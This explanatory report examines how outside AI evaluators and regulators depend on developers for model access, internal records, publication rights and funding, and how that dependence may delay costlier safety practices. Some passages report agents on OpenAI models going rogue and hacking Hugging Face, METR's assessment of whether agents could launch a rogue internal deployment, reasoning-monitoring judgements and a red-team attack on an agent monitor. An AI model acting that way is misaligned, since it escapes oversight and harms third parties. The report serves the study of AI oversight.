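# How dependence on AI developers affects whether evaluators and regulators adopt costlier safety practices

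## What are the costlier safety practices, and what counts as delay in adopting them?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or at helping someone make a biological weapon. Outside bodies test many of the same models, and their findings carry weight because few people expect a company to judge its own product harshly. But these bodies "depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes funding", according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Several people who wrote that paper work for such bodies. An outside body that learns of a safer but more expensive way to test may put off adopting it if part of the cost would fall on the company that gives it access. It is an open question whether this happens often, and whether more ordinary causes better explain the delays.

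The developer is the company being tested. An evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices, such as the nonprofit METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to its guidance for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce requirements on developers or evaluators, so a government institute that tests models only by agreement counts as an evaluator.

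Some new laws add a body that decides who may call themselves an evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a body that designates independent verification organizations (IVOs), which check AI systems against stated criteria, and withdraws the designation from IVOs that fall short. California gave this role to its Government Operations Agency in September 2026 but did not require any developer to hire an IVO. Illinois, by contrast, will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028.

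### One model, from request to published finding

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in six weeks, and an evaluator wants to test it before then. No law requires the test.

1. The evaluator asks, or the developer invites it. Outside testing typically happens, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, when the developer opts in or commissions and pays for the work. The developer must consent to there being a test at all.
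2. The two sides sign a contract, nearly always confidential and written for the occasion, that fixes the scope, the access and the right to publish. The developer must consent to each term.
3. The developer opens a connection to the model. It chooses which versions the evaluator sees, whether the safeguards are on or off, and which internal documents go along with them. Every further layer of access needs its consent again.
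4. The developer sets the opening date and the release date, and so the number of days in between. Brundage and colleagues report that these windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often shrink to days. A longer window needs consent.
5. The evaluator runs its tests through the developer's servers. Nobody signs anything at this stage, but a low limit on queries, or an update to the model halfway through, can spoil the work, so the evaluator needs continued cooperation.
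6. The evaluator writes up its findings. Whether it may publish them depends on the contract, which makes this a consent the developer gave (or refused) at step 2. The developer also publishes its own account in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, and sometimes leaves the evaluator's name out.
7. The developer updates the model, and a fresh test before the next release starts again at step 1.

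The evaluator decides the rest: which tests to write, whom to assign, how to score the answers, and what to conclude. Once the model is on sale, the evaluator can also test whatever any customer can access. An audit law like the one in Illinois removes the need for the developer's consent at step 1, but it removes that need at later steps only if its drafters provided for that.

An evaluator or regulator depends on a developer when it needs something the developer can withhold, even if the developer never does. Brundage and colleagues describe implicit pressure on evaluators, who have a reason to soften findings before anyone asks them to because their access to the next model depends on good relations with the developer.

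### The practices

A costlier practice is a way of testing or regulating that people expect to reduce risk more than the current one does, but which requires more money, time, staff or cooperation. Six such practices recur in arguments about AI testing.

- Isolated test environments: the evaluator lets the model act only on computers cut off from the internet and from other people's systems, so that whatever it attempts stays inside the test.
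- Longer testing: the evaluator works for months where it now has days or weeks, and can follow up odd results.
- Access to model internals: the evaluator sees more than the model's answers, from its step-by-step reasoning up to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- Stronger elicitation: the evaluator works harder to draw out what the model can do, with better prompts, added tools or further training, so that the test does not understate it.
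- Trials with human participants: researchers give the model to some people and withhold it from others, then compare how well each group does at a task that stands in for a harmful one.
- Repeat testing by a second body: someone else reruns part of the evaluator's work to see whether the first result was accurate.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model questions and read its answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to each word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" based on access and duration. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and is done mostly from the outside. At the second level, an audit takes months or longer. The auditors get gray-box access and internal documents, interview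 staff, and rerun a sample of the developer's own tests. The third level is a multiyear audit with white-box access. The highest level is continuous checking, meant to catch a developer that is actively lying.

Developers have a fair point that costlier practices are not automatically safer, and any judgement that a practice is safer has to count the risks it adds. Each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that assessors should get only the minimum information they need. Kalkar and colleagues accept the security concern and propose addressing it with vetting, confidentiality duties and controlled rooms for reading sensitive material, but they would not let the developer decide which evidence is too sensitive to share. Long tests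 can also become outdated, because developers change their systems so often that a conclusion can mislead within days or weeks. If a developer replaces a model two months into a six-month study, the study protects few people.

Who can start a practice varies more within each practice than between them.

| Practice | An evaluator can do alone | The developer must agree to | Only law or a regulator can impose |
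|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environments | Isolation of the evaluator's own test computers | Isolation of tests on the developer's systems | A minimum standard for every test |
| Longer testing | Further testing after release | An earlier start or a later release | A minimum test period before release |
| Access to internals | Nothing, if the developer keeps the weights private | Reasoning, inner workings, weights | Access over the developer's objection |
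| Stronger elicitation | Better prompts and tools, more attempts | Versions without safeguards, further training | The same versions from every developer |
| Human trials | A trial with a released model | A trial with an unreleased one | A trial as a condition of release |
| Repeat testing | A rerun of published tests on a released model | The original version and the full test records | A second body with a right to both |

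Repeat testing, for example, can depend heavily on what the middle column lists. A faithful rerun may need a nearly identical version of the model and the complete original procedure, including exact prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these are often hard to get. Models also give different answers to the same question on different days. A second evaluator with only public access may therefore get a different result even if neither evaluator made a mistake.

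### Who bears the cost

Money is the cost people think of first. Evaluators cover salaries, computing and participants' fees from budgets funded by philanthropists, governments and, in some cases, developers.

These practices take up evaluators' time, and a team that spends four months on one model cannot spend those months on three others. Evaluators already choose models by expected risk and by how much they would learn, so users of the models they skip bear part of this burden, mostly without knowing it.

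Skilled staff are a separate constraint because money does not produce them quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that nonprofits and government institutes together probably have a few hundred full-time people dedicated to testing advanced models. People who are skilled at elicitation and also know a field such as virology deeply are rarer still. The developer has to commit staff too, since its engineers set up the access and answer questions.

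When a better test delays a release, the developer loses sales and falls behind any rival that did not wait, so voluntary testing can put the more careful company at a disadvantage. The benefits of the test go largely to users and bystanders, who are not involved in the testing or the release.

It helps to consider the four practices separately when asking why an evaluator was slow to adopt one. Developers have little reason to resist an evaluator isolating its test computers, since this costs them almost nothing. Pressure from developers is therefore an unlikely explanation when an evaluator puts isolation off, though it is still possible, because a team given five days to test a model may skip the set-up work. Developer pressure is a more plausible explanation when an evaluator is slow to adopt two more months of testing before release, which would cost the developer a great deal.

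### When adoption is late

Delay needs a definition that someone could show to be false in a given case. Four conditions will do. People in the field knew of the practice. The evidence they had at the time, without hindsight, gave good reason to think it safer. The body had the means, which covers money, staff, legal power and whatever access the practice requires. And it did not adopt the practice. The length of the delay then runs from the day on which the last of the first three conditions came true:

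delay = date of adoption − the latest of (date known, date of good reason, date of means)

Suppose researchers published a new method in January 2024, an accident in June 2024 exposed the weakness of the old one, and a grant in March 2025 paid for the switch. An evaluator that switched in September 2025 was six months late, because it could first afford the switch in March. A critic who counts from publication would get twenty months, but for nine of the extra fourteen months, the evaluator knew of the weakness and couldn't afford to switch.

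By the same test, no evaluator is late in failing to offer the two highest assurance levels, because Brundage and colleagues regard these as technically and organisationally out of reach for now. They expected the second-lowest level to become workable in early to mid-2026 if someone invested in protecting trade secrets and in common methods. An evaluator still at the lowest level may count as late only if that investment was made and a developer would have given it access.

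That last condition leaves a gap in the definition. If a developer refuses access, the evaluator lacks the means to adopt the practice, so no delay is counted and the definition misses the most direct effect of dependence. Refusals should be counted separately and attributed to the developer. Missing access should be attributed to the evaluator only if it never asked, or if it accepted the limit and published a reassuring result without mentioning it. Largely for this reason, Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid outcome of an evaluation. Unless its contract forbids it, an evaluator can report what it could not check.

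Even a well-measured delay does not by itself prove influence, because a body under no pressure could be equally slow. Its staff may have misjudged the danger. Its scientists may disagree about what a test measures, which is common because evaluators use different threat models and often don't state what counts as passing. If it is a public body, ministers may have told it to prioritize other work.

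Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that researchers studying older industries have repeatedly made this mistake. One of their examples is the American workplace standard for cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped pressing for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they liked the standard because its cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many veto points in American government, or public support could equally explain why the standard survived. Another example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof that the commission did so, but it is evidence only of what Olney expected.

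### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, in the definition that Carpenter and Moss propose, is the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An industry that merely benefits has captured nobody. To support the charge, a critic has to

- state what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that someone could refute them;
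- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The two editors admit that this strict standard may miss real cases, but they accept the risk because they think false diagnoses are far more common. The closest they come to a proven American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of entry into the airline business, and even there they find the industry's role hard to prove.

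The first requirement is especially hard to meet for AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from statutes. This works when a statute requires something specific. It helps little with a voluntary evaluator, which has no statutory duties, or with a law like California's that developers are free to ignore.

Delay can meet the second requirement, even though a regulator that does nothing has not moved. Carpenter and Moss describe corrosive capture, in which firms make the writing, application or enforcement of rules weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. The baseline is what the rule should have been, so failing to act can count. In the older theory, associated with the economist George Stigler, firms seek more regulation in order to shut out competitors. Both can apply to AI. A rich developer might welcome an expensive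 testing rule that a small rival could not afford, so a regulator's quick adoption of a costlier practice does not prove its independence.

Capture also varies in degree. Weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rules, or to replace both the rules and the agency. If industry influence led an evaluator to test a little too briefly, that would be weak capture, and the remedy would be longer tests.

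Dependence can slow an evaluator or regulator down without any capture in this sense. For example, an evaluator might never ask for a model's weights because it expects a refusal, even though the developer has done nothing to influence it. A shared outlook can have the same effect. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on how far evaluators and developers' staff share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Carpenter and Moss would call the result capture only if firms had set out to produce it and the public was worse off. Testing is delayed whether or not there is capture, but the remedies differ, because rules against lobbying and favours don't help an evaluator that holds back because it needs to be invited back.

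## What do evaluators and regulators need from developers?

Besides wanting to be invited back, an evaluator may need a developer to provide access to the model, inside information, permission to publish, money or computing credit, and help from its staff. A developer can be generous with one of these and strict with another, so an evaluator that takes no money may still have to submit every draft for approval. METR has written openly about its compromises, which makes it easy to study but may also make it look more dependent than organizations that don't disclose theirs.

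### Access to models

A developer decides who sees an unreleased model and in what form, but it loses most of that control once it publishes the weights. METR's *Featured Research* lists three assessments from 2025 that METR carried out without company involvement, all of models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families.

METR's history gives some idea of how much access matters to an evaluator. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it tried out tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that it lacked the access for a proper evaluation and did not want the work called an audit. Three years later, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks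 on their own) could start a "rogue deployment" inside these companies, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that deep access and broad analysis allowed METR to reach a conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR wrote this for its donors and had reason to present the project well, but the claim is easy to believe because an evaluator can hardly put a limit on what a company's best internal model might do without ever having seen it.

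Longer testing, stronger elicitation and work on model internals all depend on the access developers give. So does assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of a single model at its release, another costly practice that METR tried in the same project. METR considers this much more promising for finding risks from misaligned models, because developers use their models internally before anyone else sees them. A developer that offers access only around a release makes such an assessment impossible, even if it never refuses a request.

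When an evaluator reviews a developer's safety report, the developer has chosen which models the report covers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews a report Anthropic dated February 2026, applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It therefore doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had by the time METR finished the review.

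### Inside information

Tests on a model show what it can do, but little about how the developer uses it internally, how closely anyone monitors it, or what has recently gone wrong. To learn these things, evaluators and regulators need transcripts, incident logs, details of training and interviews with staff, all of which the developer can withhold.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models went rogue during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Dependence on OpenAI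 did not stop these evaluators from taking three times as long as planned, but the extra time was useful because they had noticed the gaps. A less experienced team might have left after two days without realizing that the record was incomplete.

Some reassuring findings rest on facts that outsiders cannot easily check. In its spring assessment, METR judged that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most capable models needed written reasoning for hard tasks. Part of the evidence was information about the models' architecture, which showed that none of them could do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR also used four benchmarks to test how models performed without reasoning, so it would still have had some evidence if the companies had kept the architecture secret, but its conclusion would have been weaker.

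Developers have reasons to be careful with such information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

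METR's confidentiality precautions make it harder for outsiders to judge how much it depends on AI developers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which METR applies to information about its relationships with AI companies, its funding, and its access to models. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find out what METR has asked a developer for and what the developer refused.

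### Permission to publish

METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Under some later arrangements, it had to submit reports to the company for review and approval. The four developers in the spring 2026 assessment had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR sent them a draft a week before publication.

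In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, because they feared for their trade secrets. The companies also worried that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee, might take secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

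Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

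The claims about the negotiations come from people Reuters did not name, but Reuters also saw a contract whose terms can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are routine in technology companies' contracts. They matter more in safety testing because a trade secret can also be evidence that a model is dangerous, and the developer then has a say over whether the public hears about the danger.

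By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on, according to one of Reuters' sources. A week later Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported on CNA. Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators:

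- Narrow reviews: the evaluator carries out a tightly limited investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier.
- Wider access: the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public.
- Employee-like access: the evaluator works inside the company, with publication rights similar to those for wider access. METR is in this tier.

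Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay closed even to METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it does not reveal the removed material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions only "certain model architecture details", which Anthropic can redact, so it is unclear how much METR will learn about architecture. If Anthropic shared nothing about it, METR would find it harder to repeat its spring judgement about written reasoning for a new Anthropic model.

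SecureBio has a weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report, and it needs Anthropic's approval for everything in its review. SecureBio also knows as it writes that Anthropic will gain a say in its future role, since the company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. Anthropic says it requires this approval from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. A careless report could also help someone build a weapon, which is a good reason for secrecy. But Anthropic could handle that risk with narrow redactions, as it does with METR, so the risk does not explain why SecureBio needs approval for the whole report.

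Limits on publication also reduce the value of costlier tests. An evaluator that works on a model for six months and cannot report the result has informed only the developer. A confidentiality clause may well also cover the records that a second body needs to repeat the tests. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The interviews would have to take place without a company observer in the room.

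### Money and computing credit

A developer can pay an evaluator and can also let the evaluator use its models for free. Free use matters because companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and an evaluator that gives a model hundreds of attempts at a long task uses many tokens.

METR accepts free tokens from AI companies but does not accept compensation for risk assessments or any other funding from them. It also says it cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. When Barnes gave donations from such employees as an example of METR's conflicting incentives in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR was still open to them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the money stayed below half of its funding.

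In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. With that much money, METR could probably buy tokens if a developer stopped providing them for free, although it calls the free tokens "significant" and gives no figure for them. But a developer can refuse to sell access to an unreleased model at any price.

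Critics still question METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Both can be right, since an investor in Anthropic is neither an AI company nor an executive of one.

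Anthropic, by contrast, pays its first embedded evaluator directly. It named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, to the role in September 2026. Anthropic says it pays directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled funds or governments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its six months, but the money is meant to build capacity and not all of it will go towards checking Anthropic.

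Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, and it helps companies and governments deploy AI. This conflicts with an open letter that more than 100 AI researchers had signed by the day of the announcement, and more than 200 by mid-October. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's payments to Faculty depend on Faculty's findings, but the condition on other business is harder for Faculty to meet. Anthropic wrote in its own post that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty does not meet the financial part of that standard, and METR's six employees arguably do not meet the operational part, since they work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's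 computers.

It is too early to say whether the payments affect Faculty's work. Anthropic promised Faculty access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, but the details were still being worked out in September. In October, Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

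Trials with human participants depend on money more than most practices do, and an evaluator that relies on one developer's money can run such a trial only if that developer agrees to fund it. An evaluator with several funders has more freedom. According to Epoch AI's *Support us*, the research group gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with the British government and with AI companies, including Google. It could therefore lose one of these contracts and keep operating.

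### Staff and professional ties

Evaluators need help from developers' engineers, but they also compete with developers for the same few experts. Barnes wrote that METR's main constraint was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that recruiting depended partly on fundraising because AI companies offered "skyrocketing" pay. A developer can therefore unintentionally slow an evaluator's work on better elicitation by hiring the people who would have done it.

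A dispute at OpenAI suggests that employees who deal with evaluators may risk their jobs by doing so. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to third-party safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

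OpenAI rejects this account. It said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, but it did not say publicly what else the three had done.

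Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Korbak suspects that OpenAI's real motive was his warnings that the industry is losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and that his contact with METR was a pretext. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its employees have seen that they can lose their jobs over a mistake in dealing with an evaluator. The three researchers say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. A nervous engineer may answer an evaluator's questions slowly or pass them to a lawyer, which makes it harder to do assessments that rely on interviews and internal documents. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article.

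Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked the company's internal system for catching misbehaving agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI evidently did not stop METR from publishing, but the exercise may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is weak evidence of what access METR will get in future.

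### The next invitation

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that the hope of working with developers again influenced its spring assessment. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

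This is good evidence, because an evaluator gains little by admitting such things. It doesn't show that the effect was large, since a careful evaluator under no pressure would also leave out claims it could not defend. The right to leave quietly is more worrying, because a company with alarming results could have withdrawn. The public would then have seen results only from companies that were content to have them published. Readers cannot know whether any company withdrew before the results for the other four were published.

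METR and Redwood made a similar admission about the Hugging Face investigation. They changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. When drafting and redacting the report, they considered the risk that it would deter other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. Evaluators have a selfish reason to worry about that, but the public would also lose if developers stopped inviting outsiders.

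An evaluator can harshly criticize a developer in public without losing access. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR 2026). One of its objections was that Anthropic relied on a survey of how people used its model that was too small and poorly framed to reveal much about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is a single case, and Anthropic had chosen to work with METR on reviews of its reports. A developer less interested in criticism might have responded differently.

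The proposal to bar embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once would make evaluation organizations more dependent on their next invitation from a developer. If an organization's best people all work inside one developer and that developer ends the arrangement, the organization has nowhere else to send them quickly. The rule would also make it harder for the same experts to apply the same test at several companies and compare the results.

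### Government institutes and the EU AI Office

Public bodies have their own budgets and don't need a developer's money, but many still need its consent to test unreleased models. Developers take part voluntarily in pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. A developer can refuse them an unreleased model or offer less time than they want, as it can with METR.

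In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US government to evaluate frontier models for cyber capabilities before release. Founders Pledge reports that developers are to give agencies up to 30 days of early access. Thirty days would be generous compared with current testing, but it is a maximum, so an agency that wanted to test for three months would need the developer's agreement for the other two. Because the order focuses on cyber capabilities, it does not change testing for biological risks.

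Founders Pledge describes the EU AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, starting on 2 August 2026. This authority lets the Office compel developers to cooperate, whereas the British and American institutes have to ask.

However, a regulator can have legal authority and still lack technical skill. The AI Office pays METR for technical help with methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The UK institute funds METR and partners with it. METR develops its methods partly by studying models that developers choose to show it. If developers stopped showing METR their models, its advice to the two public bodies would gradually become less useful, although neither relies on METR alone.

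### If one developer withdrew

METR's list of its own risk assessments gives a rough estimate of how much a single developer matters to METR. The list had 22 entries between March 2023 and late September 2026. Nine concern only OpenAI, and seven concern only Anthropic. Three involve both companies, and one of those also involves Google and Meta. The remaining three are assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR did without the involvement of the models' developers.

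If OpenAI had refused to cooperate from the start, METR would have lost nine of its 22 assessments in their existing form and part of three others. Without Anthropic, it would have lost seven and part of the same three. These counts probably overstate the loss for simple tests, some of which METR could have run later as an ordinary customer, but they understate the loss for the Hugging Face investigation and the exercises inside companies, which METR could not have done as a customer.

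| Body | Access and information | Money and publication | What could go on if one developer withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Employee-like access at Anthropic, agreed case by case elsewhere | No payment from AI companies, but free tokens; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Work with other developers and tests of released models, but no investigations inside that company |
| SecureBio | Narrow reviews at Anthropic | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish | If Anthropic withdrew, only work based on public information and work for others |
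| Faculty (Accenture) | Promised employee-like access at Anthropic, more limited so far | Anthropic pays directly; limited publication rights | If Anthropic withdrew, only work for other developers and clients |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Public money | Tests of released models and work with other developers |
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary, with up to 30 days of early access for cyber tests under the 2026 order | Public money | Much the same as in the UK, unless the government enforced the order |
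| EU AI Office | Can compel | Public money; pays METR for technical advice | Most of its oversight, though a developer that resisted could slow it down |

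## When does it pay an evaluator to adopt the costlier practice?

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because the companies whose accounts they check also hire and pay them. In 1981 Linda DeAngelo argued that an auditor who reports a fault risks losing the income it expects from that client in later years. An AI evaluator that wants access to a developer's next model is in a comparable position, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

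### What an auditor has to lose

Simunic and Stein (1986) summarize her argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. A new auditor has to learn how the client works, so its first audit costs more than later ones. Auditors competing for new clients offer the first audit for less than it costs because they expect to make up the loss later. For example, the first audit might cost 150 and each later one 100. If auditors bid the first fee down to 110 and charge 120 in each of the next two years, the fees over three years just cover the costs. An auditor that loses the client after the first year is left 40 short, so auditors have a reason not to upset their clients.

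Hiding a fault is risky too, because the auditor's other clients may leave if someone finds out. An auditor with three such clients protects 40 by hiding a fault for one of them but puts 80 from the other two at risk, so honesty is the more profitable choice only if the chance of discovery is above one in two. An auditor with 50 clients puts 1,960 at risk, so any chance above one in 49 is enough. DeAngelo therefore expected larger auditors to be more independent.

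By this reasoning, even an AI evaluator with a large staff resembles a small audit firm, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. If an evaluator worked with four equally valuable developers, as METR did in its spring assessment, the chance of discovery would have to exceed one in three. METR's work is more concentrated than that, since 19 of the 22 assessments on its list involved OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

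Simunic and Stein doubted the argument because nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year, and because DeAngelo said little about why a company would want a good audit. The second doubt matters more for AI. A company leaves a discredited auditor because investors no longer believe the accounts that auditor signs. A developer has the same reason to leave a discredited evaluator only if its customers, investors or government care who tested the model.

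DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's judgement, that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions. It applies easily to AI. An evaluator that finds 60 percent of dangerous abilities and reports half of those discloses 30 percent to the public, the same as one that finds 30 percent and reports them all. Most costlier practices raise the chance of finding a danger, but an evaluator that expects to keep quiet about what it finds has little reason to pay for them.

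Simunic and Stein found DeAngelo vague on how an auditor's future income affects its chance of discovering a fault. In a more recent model of a related question, evaluators choose how well to search.

### A game between evaluators and developers

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game to model regulatory markets, a proposal in which governments set safety targets and developers must hire a licensed private body to show that they meet them. Bova and colleagues call these bodies private regulators, but they do an evaluator's job and can also have an unsafe developer slowed down.

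1. Each evaluator chooses thorough or cheap testing. Thorough testing costs 1 unit more and catches an unsafe developer 60 percent of the time. Cheap testing never catches one.
2. Developers see which kind of testing they face.
3. Each developer decides whether to take safety precautions. It may always take them, never take them, or take them only under thorough testing.
4. The government pays evaluators 1.2 units. Under a bounty, it pays only for unsafe developers that an evaluator catches. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, it always pays, except when an evaluator has missed an unsafe developer.

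Developers respond to thorough testing because they are in a race. In the paper's main example, two developers compete for a prize worth 100 units per period. If both are careful, each wins half the time and spends 1 on precautions, for an average of 49. A developer that skips precautions works 1.5 times as fast, so it beats a careful rival and collects 150 per period. It also runs a 60 percent risk of a disaster that wipes out the gain, but it still averages 60, more than the 49 it would get if both were careful. If both skip precautions, each averages only 30, so both would be better off if both were careful, but neither gains by being careful alone.

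Under thorough testing, an evaluator has a 60 percent chance of catching a developer that skips precautions, which then has to slow down to half the speed of a careful one. Against a careful rival, the unsafe developer's payoff averages about 44, so it does better to be careful. Under cheap testing, developers go back to skipping precautions.

### Two ways to pay for testing

The table gives an evaluator's profit under each kind of payment, worked out from the paper's formulas with its own numbers.

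| What developers do | Bounty, thorough testing | Bounty, cheap testing | Vigilant, thorough testing | Vigilant, cheap testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never careful | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only under thorough testing | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes developers that watch how well evaluators test. Under the bounty, a thorough evaluator spends 1 and earns nothing because there is nobody to catch. An evaluator that tests cheaply also earns nothing, but it spends nothing extra. Evaluators therefore choose cheap testing, and developers skip precautions.

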